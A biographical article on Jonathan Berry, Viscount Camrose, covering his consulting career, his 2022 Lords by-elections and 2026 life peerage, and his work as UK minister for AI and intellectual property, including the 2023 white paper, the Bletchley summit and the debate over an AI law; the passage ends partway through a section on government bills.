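# Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose: business career, ministerial office and work in opposition

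## Background and business career before 2022

Jonathan Berry, 5th Viscount Camrose (born 26 February 1970), is a British Conservative politician who spent most of his working life as a management consultant. He inherited his title in 2016, took a seat in the House of Lords in April 2022, and was the UK's minister for artificial intelligence (AI) and intellectual property from March 2023 until the Conservatives lost the general election in July 2024. He then spoke for the opposition on science and technology. According to the dates in UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose*, he sat in the Lords until 29 April 2026, when a new law removed the hereditary peers. He returned that June with a life peerage.

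He graduated from Durham University in 1993 and took a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University in 2000. He was head of change management at BP from 2008 to 2009, founded a company in 2010, and was working for the consultancy Chaucer Group when he entered the Lords. He also worked for Pfizer, Shell and the consultancy Expressworks, but his published biographies don't give the dates.

The UK Parliament has an elected chamber, the House of Commons, and an unelected one, the House of Lords. The party that can command a majority in the Commons forms the government. Members of the Lords revise bills and question ministers. Most are life peers, whose children cannot inherit their titles or seats. Hereditary peers inherit their titles, which generally brought a seat until the House of Lords Act 1999 allowed only a limited number of them, the excepted hereditary peers, to stay. When one of these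 died or retired, a by-election filled the vacancy, and Camrose entered the Lords this way. In both chambers, the members who speak officially for the government or the opposition sit on the front benches. A shadow minister speaks for the opposition on a minister's subject and questions that minister. Camrose was a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, the lowest of the three ranks of minister, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government created in February 2023 and abolished in July 2026.

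### Education

Camrose's first degree was in French and German. His second was a master's in industrial administration from Carnegie Mellon's Tepper School of Business, though some biographies call it a Master of Business Administration (MBA). *Regulating AI in the UK*, a profile by Rembold on the university's website, dates the master's to 2000 but does not cover the seven years between the two degrees.

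Camrose says the part of the course that stayed with him was operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that looks for the best decision among a very large number of possible ones. For example, a company with three warehouses and fifty shops has to decide how many crates each warehouse will send to each shop, 150 numbers in all. It wants the lowest total transport cost, but no warehouse can send more than it holds and every shop must get what it ordered. There are too many combinations to try them all, but an algorithm can quickly find the cheapest plan and show that no cheaper one exists. He told Rembold that "seeing how algorithms and data could produce optimal answers" had been very powerful for him, and that he became comfortable with applying logic to data "in general", though he does not claim a specialist's training.

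Camrose took courses in AI at Carnegie Mellon and then at Birkbeck, University of London, according to Fraser's autumn 2023 interview with him, *Why Britain's AI minister isn't a tech bro*. Fraser does not say when he studied at Birkbeck or mention a qualification from there. Camrose said in the interview that his interest in AI went back further. His father, the science writer Adrian Berry, wrote a book about AI called *The Super-Intelligent Machine*, which Camrose thought he must have read at about eleven.

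### Change management and technology transfer

Change management, the trade he went into, is the work of getting an organisation's staff to adopt a new system or way of working. For example, an oil company might want its maintenance crews to record repairs on tablets instead of paper. Engineers write the software, while the change manager starts by asking the crews who fills in the forms, who reads them, and what each of those people will have to do differently. If supervisors use the paper forms to plan the next shift, the tablets must give them the same list, or they will keep asking for paper. The change manager tries the tablets at one site, has the engineers fix the problems the crew had there, and trains the other sites. Then the company sets a date after which nobody accepts a paper form. A few months later, someone has to check that repairs are being recorded in the new system, because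 a crew that dislikes it may have gone back to notebooks.

Camrose uses the term "technology transfer" more loosely than is common, since it often means moving inventions from university laboratories into companies. He described it to Rembold as taking the possibilities in a technology and getting them "to a point where somebody could gain value from them", and said that this interests him much more than how the technology works. He prefers to ask, "So what? What are we supposed to do with this?"

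Camrose gave Fraser a small example of this thinking. Another member of the Lords had told him that he would pay a small fee for the chatbot ChatGPT instead of hiring a new researcher. Camrose advised him to hire the researcher anyway but change the job, so that the researcher would manage many AI-assisted projects at once instead of working on one in great detail. This is a change manager's answer, since it starts from the person's work and fits the tool to it. The interview does not cover whether the colleague took the advice or whether it would have saved any money.

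Both interviews date from after his appointment as AI minister, when any interviewer would have asked about technology. Camrose had earlier described his career when he stood in a by-election for a Lords seat in February 2022. His statement, which was limited to 75 words, appears in the House of Lords' *Conservative hereditary peers' by-election* (2022). He called himself a "management consultant, business-founder and investor" who advised clients, from small enterprises to global corporations, on how to adapt to a changing world. He did not mention technology. The two accounts are compatible, but he presented himself to the Lords as a consultant, and his technology expertise became prominent only later.

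### Posts from Pfizer to Grenoble

Rembold credits him with more than twenty years in change management and technology adoption, including leadership roles at Pfizer, BP, Shell and Expressworks International. The profile gives no dates for these posts and describes no projects. Its wording also calls for some caution, because it says the prime minister was looking for someone to lead DSIT, when the job was a junior one.

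The official citation for his life peerage is more exact about his job titles. It appears in the UK government's *Peers Nominated by the Leader of the Labour Party*, which also covers the Conservative nominees. According to the citation, he led change management for digital transformations (large-scale moves of a company's work onto new software) at both oil companies. At Expressworks he was European practice director, running one line of the consultancy's business in Europe. The citation omits Pfizer and gives no dates.

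Of these four employers, only BP is listed with dates, 2008 to 2009, and the order of the others is uncertain. It is unclear whether Shell employed him directly or hired him through a consultancy. In 2010 he founded Camrose Communications Ltd. He called himself a "business-founder" in his candidate's statement, presumably referring partly to this company. His biographies do not cover what it sold or how long it traded.

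The end of his business career is better documented because members of the Lords must declare their jobs, directorships and larger shareholdings in a public register. Consolidate's *Viscount Camrose*, a third-party copy of his entries, lists two paid posts under 20 May 2022. He was a management consultant with Chaucer Group until 31 January 2023, almost ten months after he joined the House and five weeks before he became a minister. He told Fraser that the offer of office came "completely out of the blue", so he may have left for some other reason. He was also an adjunct professor at Grenoble Ecole de Management, a French business school, until 31 May 2022. The entries give no start date for either post and no subject for the teaching.

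### Business interests registered in 2022

Besides these two jobs, Camrose declared various companies and one university role in May and June 2022, which Consolidate lists as follows.

| Company or body | What it did | His interest |
|---|---|---|
| Tickle Hudson Ltd | Consultancy on environmental technology for domestic use | Director, shareholder and person with significant control |
| Camrose Management Ltd | Dormant personal services company | Director |
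| The 140 Investment Managers Ltd | Acted as authorised corporate director of an investment fund | Non-executive director and shareholder |
| The 140 Trustee Company Ltd | Trustee and administrator for family trusts | Non-executive director |
| Stamford Investment Trust Ltd | Administration for the family office | Non-executive director |
| Reaction Engines Ltd | Technology for reaching space | Shareholder |
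| Addactive Ltd | Online bookings for UK campsites | Shareholder |
| British American Tobacco | Tobacco | Shareholder |
| School of Life Sciences, Royal Holloway, University of London | Teaching and research | Member of the industry advisory board |

Tickle Hudson is the only trading company here that Camrose controlled. Under UK law, a "person with significant control" typically holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. An authorised corporate director is the firm legally responsible for running a certain type of investment fund. A family office manages the wealth of a single family. At least two of Camrose's directorships, at Stamford and The 140 Trustee Company, were related to managing family wealth and had little to do with consulting.

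A personal services company is one through which a consultant sells his own work. Camrose Management was dormant in 2022, but ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Camrose applied to use it for a new consultancy after he left office. ACOBA was the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs. Camrose Communications, which he founded in 2010, is not among the 2022 entries.

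UK Parliament's official register confirms the 2022 dates for The 140 Investment Managers, Tickle Hudson, Addactive and British American Tobacco. It no longer includes many lapsed entries, so the dates for Chaucer and Grenoble, and the holding in Reaction Engines, come from Consolidate's copy.

### The maiden speech

Camrose summarised this career in his maiden speech, his first in the chamber, on 27 June 2022. He was speaking at the second reading of the Social Housing (Regulation) Bill, the debate on the bill's general principles. He held no front-bench post at the time and spoke for himself. The speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Viscount Camrose debates involving the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2022).

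His great-grandfather, the first viscount, had built a newspaper group that included the *Daily Telegraph*, the *Sunday Times* and the *Financial Times*, and Camrose told the House that growing up among journalists had put him off becoming one. He went into management and consulting instead. The work took him to London, Redcar, Birmingham, many parts of Europe, several large cities in west Africa, and the United States. He listed his industries as international development, shipping, pharmaceuticals, oil and gas, financial services and manufacturing. Pfizer, BP and Shell account for at least the pharmaceuticals and the oil and gas. He did not say which employer took him where, or when.

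He said this experience had given him a strong interest in what makes people and their organisations productive. He then proposed to look at the bill as a management consultant would, by asking whether it would make social housing residents substantially safer and better housed, and whether it balanced their needs against those of their landlords.

On safety, he singled out the requirement that landlords appoint a health and safety lead with the authority, capacity and resources to do the job. Risk management fails, he said, when people do not know who is supposed to decide or who holds the budget for the resulting changes. He cited Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017. One team there had marked fire extinguishers for decommissioning, but nobody had decommissioned them because it was not clear whose task that was. He therefore wanted "a single properly resourced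 person" to answer for all safety decisions. The person would need resources because someone without a budget could be blamed for a fault they were unable to repair.

On the balance of needs, Camrose answered that the bill put the tenant first and that this suited everyone, because a landlord who satisfied the tenant would also satisfy the regulator. This is less convincing, because it explains why a landlord would face one clear demand instead of two competing ones, but not why meeting that demand would be profitable. Camrose saw this difficulty, and said that landlords also had to be willing to enter the market and compete at a time of tight public money, inflation and too few affordable homes. He hoped that stable and balanced regulation would help to encourage them, but gave no figures on what the new duties would cost.

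Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative life peer, spoke next (Parallel Parliament's *Social Housing (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2022)). He praised Camrose's "highly relevant abilities and interests", but custom requires compliments after a maiden speech, so this is weak evidence of them. Camrose had welcomed the clarity of the new arrangements. Young pointed out that tenants could now complain to two bodies with overlapping powers, the Housing Ombudsman and the Regulator of Social Housing, and that the written agreement between them did not settle which did what. This was the same kind of ambiguity that Camrose had blamed for the fire extinguishers, now between the oversight bodies, and Young wanted the agreement rewritten to remove it.

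## How he won, lost and regained a seat in the House of Lords

Camrose had held his title for six years when he made that speech. He inherited it on 19 April 2016, according to History of Parliament's *Peerage Holding*, but a hereditary peerage no longer brought an automatic seat in the Lords. He lost a by-election in February 2022 and won another seven weeks later.

### Why the title brought no seat

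The first section of the House of Lords Act 1999 ended membership of the House by right of a hereditary peerage. The second excepted 90 people and the holders of two ceremonial offices, the Earl Marshal and the Lord Great Chamberlain. Each of the 90 kept the seat for life, or "until an Act of Parliament provides to the contrary". Because the exception covered the person rather than the title, when an excepted hereditary peer died, his heir inherited the title but not the seat, which was filled by a by-election.

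The House's standing orders (its rules of procedure) divided the seats by party. The House of Lords' *Hereditary peers* (2025) lists 42 for the Conservatives, 28 for the crossbenchers (members who belong to no party), three for the Liberal Democrats and two for Labour. The whole House chose the other 15. According to Erskine May (2019), the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, a by-election had to be held within three months of a vacancy, and only a party's own excepted hereditary peers could vote to fill its seat. The number of hereditary seats each party had to fill therefore did not depend on general election results.

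When the whole House filled a seat in November 2021, 264 peers took part, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Hereditary Peers and Hereditary Peer By-Elections*. The Conservative seats that Camrose tried for in 2022 had only 45 electors in February and 46 in March.

Far more people could stand than could vote. Any hereditary peer could be a candidate if his name was on a register kept by the Clerk of the Parliaments, the House's most senior official. The House of Lords issued a code of conduct for the March 2022 contest, which barred candidates from offering the electors hospitality or money, trying to discredit one another, or canvassing near the room where the by-election was taking place. The ban on canvassing had little effect because voting was online.

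### The two by-elections of 2022

Viscount Ridley retired on 17 December 2021 and Lord Rotherwick on 1 February 2022, according to UK Parliament's *By-elections in the House of Lords*. Both had held Conservative seats. The electors voted on 8 February to replace Ridley and on 29 March to replace Rotherwick.

Both contests used the alternative vote, in which electors rank as many candidates as they like. The first count covers only first preferences, and a candidate with at least half the votes wins. If nobody has that many, the candidates with the fewest votes drop out and each of their ballots passes to the next choice marked on it. This repeats until someone reaches half. The figures below are from the House of Lords' *Conservative hereditary peers' by-election, February 2022* (2022) and *Conservative hereditary peers' by-election, March 2022* (2022).

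| Candidate | February, first count | February, second count | March, only count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Strathcarron | 17 | 18 | Did not stand |
| Viscount Camrose | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Lord Ashcombe | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Earl of Limerick | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Earl De La Warr | 3 | 3 | Did not stand |
| Viscount Monckton of Brenchley | 1 | Out | Did not stand |
| Lord Windlesham | 1 | Out | 1 |
| Lord Napier and Ettrick | Did not stand | Did not stand | 1 |
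| Candidates with no votes | 3 candidates | Out | 4 candidates |
| Total votes | 36 | 36 | 37 |
| Votes needed to win | 18 | 18 | 19 |

In February Lord Strathcarron had 17 first preferences, one short of the half he needed to win. The three candidates with no votes and the two with one vote each were eliminated. One of those two ballots passed to Strathcarron and the other to the Earl of Limerick. Strathcarron then had 18 votes, as many as the remaining four candidates combined, so he won. If the rule had required more than half, the count would have continued with De La Warr's elimination. Camrose came second with a third of Strathcarron's votes.

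In March a candidate needed 19 of the 37 votes to win, which was half rounded up under the rule. Camrose had 20 and the other eight candidates had 17 between them, so he won on first preferences and no transfers were needed. He finished eight votes ahead of Lord Ashcombe, but if two of his supporters had put someone else first, he would have had 18 and the count would have gone to transfers.

His vote had more than tripled in seven weeks, most likely because Strathcarron was no longer a candidate (he was now one of the electors). Strathcarron, De La Warr and Monckton had taken 21 first preferences in February, and one more elector voted in March, making 22 votes available. Camrose gained 14 votes on his February score, Ashcombe gained seven, and Napier and Ettrick, a new candidate, got one. The ballot was secret, so individual electors may have switched in other ways, but the totals fit Camrose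 and Ashcombe, the two runners-up in February, sharing the votes of the three who were no longer standing.

### What he offered the electors

The House of Lords printed Camrose's 75-word statement for the February contest. Besides describing his business experience, he wrote that he was 51, lived in London, belonged to the Conservative Party and had always voted for it. He hoped to use his "expertise and energy" to improve the reputation of the Lords and public recognition of its work. He also promised to take part enthusiastically, since he controlled his own time.

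He did not name AI or any other subject as one he wanted to speak on. Several rivals were more specific. Strathcarron offered experience in media, digital business and the creative industries, and said he could be useful to the Communications and Digital Committee. Limerick listed five languages besides English (French, Russian, Spanish, Arabic and Wolof), and named foreign policy and trade among his interests. Windlesham, who had studied electronic engineering, said he could look at policy "from a technical perspective".

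An elector who wanted a technology specialist in February would have had better reasons to pick Strathcarron or Windlesham than the future AI minister.

### Criticism and defence of the by-elections

The Labour peer Lord Grocott, who had introduced several bills to abolish these by-elections, commented on the results when the Clerk announced them. Hansard's *Wednesday 9th February 2022* (2022) records him pointing out that all ten candidates were Conservatives, that only Conservatives could vote, and that every candidate and elector was a man. He predicted that the next winner would also be a male Conservative hereditary peer.

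Camrose won. Hansard's *Wednesday 30th March 2022* (2022) records that, on the day of the result, Grocott congratulated him on joining a group of 46 people who had picked five members of Parliament in less than a year. Grocott said the governing party could not have lost, and that the nearest comparison he could find abroad was North Korea. He also wondered how a voter could prove his descent from an earl several centuries back, since a driving licence would not be enough.

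Lord Young of Cookham took the opposite view in June, when he replied to Camrose's maiden speech. According to Hansard, he said Camrose had come in "the hard way", by competing against many well-qualified candidates, whereas life peers like himself "simply had to catch the eye of the Prime Minister". He added that the other recent winners he could see in the chamber all attended regularly.

Young was right that Camrose had faced competition, but there was less of it than the number of candidates suggests, because four of his eight rivals in March got no first preferences. Young's comparison also does not answer Grocott's main objection. A contest can be hard for the candidates and still exclude everyone without an inherited title. A prime minister's power over life peerages is a reason to change how life peers are chosen, but it does little to justify reserving other seats for hereditary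 peers.

### Eleven months on the back benches

Camrose became a member of the House of Lords on 6 April 2022 and was a backbencher, with no official post for the government or the opposition, until he became a minister on 7 March 2023. He could now vote in the by-elections, and the House listed him as an elector for the one in October 2022. Ashcombe, his closest rival in March 2022, won a seat in that by-election.

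His only committee post in this period was on the Committee on AI in Weapon Systems. The House set it up in January 2023 at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). It examined how the armed forces might use AI in weapons, including autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator.

UK Parliament's membership record lists Camrose as a "Member" of the committee from 31 January to 7 March 2023, and the UK government's citation for his life peerage says only that he served on it, though one conference biography calls him its co-chair. The chairman was Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher, who told the House that it had been a privilege to chair it (Hansard, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024).

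Camrose served on the committee for five weeks of its ten-month inquiry. It began hearing evidence in March, and he had left by its second session on 30 March, for which the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists Lisvane in the chair and Grocott among the members. The final report called for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment, and criticised the Ministry of Defence for falling short of its own aims. Camrose had been a minister for almost nine months when the report came out, so its conclusions are no guide to his views. His appointment to the committee suggests he was interested in AI before he became the minister for it. The appointment began on the day his job at Chaucer Group ended, though the records do not connect the two.

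### The 2026 Act

Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to remove the hereditary peers, and introduced a bill that September, two months after taking office. The House had already paused the by-elections. Ministers argued in the UK government's *Hereditary Peers Bill passes in House of Lords* (2026) that no family should have places in Parliament reserved for it by birth, and described the 1999 exception, which had lasted for more than 26 years, as an interim measure.

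The main provision of the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* deletes the exception in section 2 of the 1999 Act, so the general exclusion in section 1 applies to everyone. The Act became law on 18 March, but this provision took effect at the end of the parliamentary session, on 29 April. From then on, any writ of summons (the document that calls a member to Parliament) issued for a hereditary peerage had no effect. The Act also ended the House's power to decide disputed claims to hereditary titles, so Grocott's question about proving one's descent is no longer a matter for the Lords.

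There were 85 excepted hereditary peers on 10 March 2026, when the bill finished its passage through the Lords, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. All were men, and 44 were Conservatives. Camrose had served for four years and one month by the Library's count, a short time for the group. Lord Trefgarne, who retired in March, had served for more than 63 years.

### The life peerage

The government had agreed to soften the effect on the opposition. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House of Lords, told members that the Conservatives relied heavily on the experience of hereditary peers, especially on the front bench and in committees. The Conservatives would therefore get an agreed number of life peerages and could choose their nominees from inside or outside the House. The House of Lords Appointments Commission would vet the nominees for propriety, which covers their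 conduct and standing but not their ability.

The UK government's *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026), published on 12 May, names 26 new life peers, all of them former hereditary members. Two were Labour nominees and nine were crossbenchers. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, nominated the other 15, including Camrose, so about a third of the 44 Conservatives could return. The list also included Ashcombe but not Strathcarron, who had beaten both Camrose and Ashcombe in February 2022. By 2026 Strathcarron no longer sat as a Conservative.

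The citations show that the party valued work in Parliament. Nine of the 15 Conservatives were serving as shadow ministers, party leaders in the Lords or whips, who organise a party's votes. This fits the reason Smith had given. Camrose's citation lists his post as shadow minister for science, innovation and technology first, followed by his time as a minister, his committee work and, last, his business career.

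Civil Service World's *Latest civil service & public affairs moves* dates his new title, Baron Berry, to 12 June 2026, just over six weeks after he lost his seat. The full title is Baron Berry, of Aldsworth in the County of Gloucestershire. The House still calls him Viscount Camrose because its standing orders give precedence to a member's higher title. His heir will inherit the viscountcy but not the seat.

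In 2022 Camrose needed an inherited title to stand, and then the support of 20 Conservative hereditary peers, who did not have to give their reasons. In 2026 one party leader chose him, within a number agreed with the government, and the published reasons were mostly his work in Parliament. The second choice was more clearly based on his record, but fewer people made it, and the public had no vote in either. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for an elected second chamber, welcomed the 2026 Act in *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time* but objected that political appointments still dominate the House. Camrose's return also depended partly on his inherited title, because he had built his parliamentary record in a seat that only a hereditary peer could have won.

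## Minister for AI and intellectual property, March 2023 to July 2024

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, appointed Camrose to a new post at DSIT on 7 March 2023, eleven months after Camrose took his seat in the Lords. Camrose told Fraser that the chief whip had called to offer him the job and that he "pretended to think about it for two days". He guessed that Sunak's office had asked the Lords for someone who knew the subject.

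Lord Grocott's objection to the hereditary peers' by-elections now applied to the government too. Twenty Conservative hereditary peers had put Camrose in Parliament, where ministers must sit by convention. MPs could not question him in the Commons chamber either, because members of the Lords may not speak there, according to the Institute for Government's *Ministers in the Lords*. Every department needs a minister in the Lords, and Camrose's colleagues in the Commons answered to MPs for the same policy, but Sunak did not have to choose a hereditary peer. He could have chosen a life peer, or given a peerage to someone he wanted in the government. The House of Lords Library counts 41 people since 2015 who became ministers on joining the House or soon afterwards. Camrose did not discuss the objection with Fraser or Rembold.

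He held the post without a salary. The law allows only 109 ministerial salaries at a time. The Cabinet Office named him among the unpaid ministers in a March 2024 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Viscount Camrose Alert Sample*.

### The work of a Lords minister

A minister in the Lords answers for everything his department does, whereas one in the Commons mostly answers questions on his own subjects. The Lords minister also defends the department's policy in debates and takes its bills through the House, often with no departmental colleague there to share the work. Expert peers can make the job harder. Baroness Stowell, a former Lords minister, told the Institute for Government that she had often faced the world's leading authority on the topic under debate. She later chaired the committee that questioned Camrose about AI.

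Some of this work had little to do with AI. In spring 2024 Camrose answered a written question about whether two pornography websites complied with data protection law. When he could not answer a point in debate, he wrote to the members afterwards, as he did on 24 April about the enforcement of rules on sending personal data abroad (Camrose, 2024). He told Fraser that he had used ChatGPT to summarise the Online Safety Bill because the job required him to absorb a lot of information quickly.

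His brief covered AI, intellectual property, cyber security, the Geospatial Commission (which dealt with location data) and Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023), from the trade mark attorneys' professional body CITMA, described this as much narrower than the briefs of earlier intellectual property ministers. Conference organisers billed him as the UK's first minister for AI, but the official description of his AI duties was "supporting the delivery" of the government's AI programme in the Lords, according to *The Viscount Camrose*, a page from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

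Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, led the department and its AI policy. Rembold attributes her job to Camrose, who was two ranks below her. In the Commons, Paul Scully was minister for tech and the digital economy in 2023. Sunak also took a close interest in AI policy, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's new taskforce on advanced AI, reported directly to him and Donelan.

### The 2023 white paper

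The government's white paper setting out its policy on AI regulation came out in the month Camrose was appointed. He told Stowell's committee that it was the main product of the time before he took on the role. He therefore inherited the policy, although Rembold credits him and his team with creating it.

The government chose principles-based regulation, under which existing regulators would apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and governance, and contestability and redress. The last means that people can challenge a decision and have a wrong one put right. The government proposed no AI law and no new AI regulator.

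For example, a hospital might buy software that looks for tumours in scans. The medicines regulator already treated such software much like a medical device, as Lord Kakkar told the House in July 2023. Under the white paper, the regulator would keep that job and would also ask whether doctors can find out how the software reaches its results, whether it works equally well for all groups of patients, who is responsible for a mistake, and how a patient could contest one. The financial regulators would ask the same questions about a bank's lending software. A small team in DSIT, the central AI risk function, would look for risks that crossed sectors or that no regulator had noticed.

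The EU was preparing its AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets fixed duties for others according to their risk. After leaving office, Camrose told Rembold that such "very prescriptive" rules would not work because the technology moved too fast. He also argued that AI poses different problems in finance, healthcare and the military, so each field's existing regulator should stay in charge.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, argued against this on 14 November 2023. He said British companies would follow American and EU rules anyway in order to sell there, and the UK would end up with other countries' regulation and none of its own. Camrose replied that UK rules had to work alongside foreign ones, and that data protection, equality, competition and human rights law already covered AI. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that reprints Hansard. Camrose's second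 point was a fair correction, but his first did not answer Browne, since a country without its own AI rules has less influence on how others write theirs.

The plan also depended on regulators who were not ready. The Bishop of Leeds told Camrose that regulators had assured the committee they could deal with whatever was coming, while admitting they had no idea what it was. The government later gave the regulators £10 million to build up their AI skills. It had committed £400 million to the AI Safety Institute, which tested models but was not a regulator.

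### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

During 2023 the government began to talk more about the dangers of AI. Camrose admitted to the committee that the white paper's tone had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety", though he said its content had not. He called the choice between innovation and safety false, because people would not adopt a technology they had no reason to trust.

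The new emphasis led to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, which focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Donelan opened the summit, while Camrose's part was mainly to explain and defend it. Two weeks beforehand, he joined Donelan and Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, at a meeting with over 100 business leaders, according to UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023).

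Labour's technology spokesmen complained that the focus on frontier AI neglected harms already happening, such as disinformation, biased models and threats to jobs. Camrose told UKTN that frontier risks were "just one piece" of the puzzle and that other international bodies were working on the rest. Liz Truss wanted Sunak, her successor, to reconsider China's invitation because China had a fundamentally different attitude to AI. Camrose answered in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the talks would cover safety, not technical progress, which Britain would share only with allies. He said that having one method of ensuring safety for China and another for everyone else "would not be safe".

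He had described his hopes for the summit to Fraser as a three-layer cake: a shared statement of the risks at the bottom, then steps towards deciding what governments and companies should do differently, and a demonstration of AI doing good on top. The summit produced the bottom layer and some of the second. UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a government statement made by Scully and repeated by Camrose in the Lords, reported that 28 governments had signed a declaration on the risks. Leading companies had also agreed to independent testing of their next models, but this was voluntary.

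The AI Safety Institute grew out of Hogarth's taskforce. Rembold writes that Camrose and his team launched it, but the government's announcement was headed *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Camrose told the committee that the institute would test frontier models, carry out and encourage safety research, and share information in the UK and abroad. He thought it necessary because the AI companies had done most of the safety research themselves and could not go on "marking their homework", as he put it in PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill*. When the Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen to a company that ignored the government's safety suggestions, Camrose said that it might be breaking an existing rule, and that if it was not, its refusal would be evidence that a new rule was needed.

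### What he said about AI risk

The Lords debated advanced AI on 24 July 2023. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative hereditary peer, devoted his speech to the possibility that humans might create something more intelligent than themselves and lose control of it. He said researchers had worked on the problem for two decades without significant progress, and asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Stowell took nearly the opposite view, warning against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from present opportunities and risks.

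Replying for the government, Camrose named superintelligence among the risks that were hard to measure and said the new central functions would monitor existential risks along with the others. He noted the "stark warnings" of AI pioneers, "however uncertain they may be" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He acknowledged Fairfax's concern but did not share his urgency, and he gave no estimate of his own.

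He spoke more freely in interviews. He told Fraser that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at intellectual tasks, was "a very serious risk", but he believed the problem could be solved by finding ways for AI systems to keep aligning their goals with human needs. He did not say how, and Fairfax's point was that nobody knew. He called himself "an optimistic realist". In the week of the summit he told City A.M. that he was most worried at that moment about deepfakes, convincing fake images and recordings, because they made it easier than ever to mislead a whole population.

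He seems to have departed from government policy on one subject, facial recognition. He told Fraser that he firmly opposed it for marketing and, in most cases, for policing, though he could see its use in a hunt for a dangerous terrorist. The policing minister, Chris Philp, had just announced plans to let the police search passport photographs.

After leaving office, Camrose told Rembold that the distance between the best and worst outcomes was far greater in science and technology than elsewhere in government. He and his colleagues used to call this the "utopia dystopia spread". AI, he said, could bring longer and wiser lives or "absolute chaos". Because "utopia dystopia spread" describes how far apart the outcomes are but not how likely each is, a minister could use the phrase to argue for either speed or caution.

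### The argument over an AI law

Camrose held that the government should legislate once it had evidence of a specific risk. Lord Ravensdale, the crossbencher who opened the July debate, suggested that the government at least put the five principles into law to give regulators stronger powers. Camrose answered only that the white paper was a first step and that the government was "unafraid" to go further.

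Pressure to legislate grew after the summit. On 14 November Lord Bassam of Brighton, for Labour, asked Camrose to commit to a law on AI, since the United States and the EU were moving ahead. Camrose said that the government opposed only legislation written before anyone understood the technology. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked if he was embarrassed that ministers seemed to give higher priority to regulating London's pedicabs. Camrose said he was not, and quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who had compared regulating AI now to regulating commercial air travel in 1925. Britain, however, had already passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920.

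Two days later he told a *Financial Times* conference that there would be no UK law on AI "in the short term". He said there was "always a risk of premature regulation", which could hold back innovation without making anyone safer, according to UKTN's *UK will not regulate AI in the ‘short term’* (2023). He was ruling out a new law but not the use of existing ones, so the headline overstated his position. In December, when a member of the Lords raised the absence of regulation, Camrose replied that he would "regret a characterisation of AI regulation in this country as non-existent" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023)).

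His best argument for waiting was that the Online Safety Bill had taken about six years to become law. AI would have advanced in that time, he told PoliticsHome, so he wanted narrow rules for problems that people could observe and measure. This approach works well for a biased recruitment tool, where a regulator can measure the harm and correct it, but less well for the loss of control that Fairfax feared, where the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. The government relied on the institute to address that risk, because its tests might reveal a dangerous ability before anyone used it. But the institute needed the companies' cooperation to run the tests, and therefore to gather evidence for making them compulsory.

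Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, tried to bring in AI legislation through a private member's bill, introduced without government backing. The bill would have created an AI Authority and required organisations that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible AI officer, according to IAPP's *UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords*. At the second reading on 22 March 2024, Holmes argued that there were social, democratic and economic reasons to legislate now (Holmes 2024, *UK AI regulation*). Fairfax supported him and spoke of "the continuing failure of the Government" to bring in its own bill.

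In his reply to the proposals, recorded in Parallel Parliament, Camrose said that the team in DSIT could coordinate the regulators without a new authority, at least at first. He argued that compulsory AI officers would burden many organisations whose use of AI carried little risk, and that a duty to label AI-generated content was premature because no labelling technology had proved workable on a large scale. He said that a law passed too soon might fail to reduce the risks, cost too much or quickly go out of date.

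Camrose also conceded a good deal. The government now believed that every country would eventually need AI legislation, as it had said in February in its response to the white paper consultation. It expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the five principles, which was close to what Ravensdale had asked for eight months earlier. It was also considering binding rules for the developers of the most capable models. By then, Camrose and Holmes disagreed mostly about timing. Camrose said that the government's approach was "right for today", and Holmes wrote afterwards that it was "not right for today" and "not enough".

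The bill passed its third reading in the Lords on 10 May. Lord Leong promised that a Labour government would urgently introduce binding regulation. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, feared that Britain had lost the momentum of the Bletchley summit. Camrose denied this, pointing out that the UK was about to co-host the next summit with South Korea. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended two weeks later. The Conservatives then lost the election before introducing either the duty on regulators or the binding rules they had planned to give the white paper's framework legal force.

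### Two government bills

Most of Camrose's legislative work concerned other subjects. He shared responsibility for the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill with Lord Offord of Garvel, a business minister, who opened its second reading on 5 December 2023. The bill gave the Competition and Markets Authority new powers to set rules of conduct for the largest technology firms and strengthened consumer protection.

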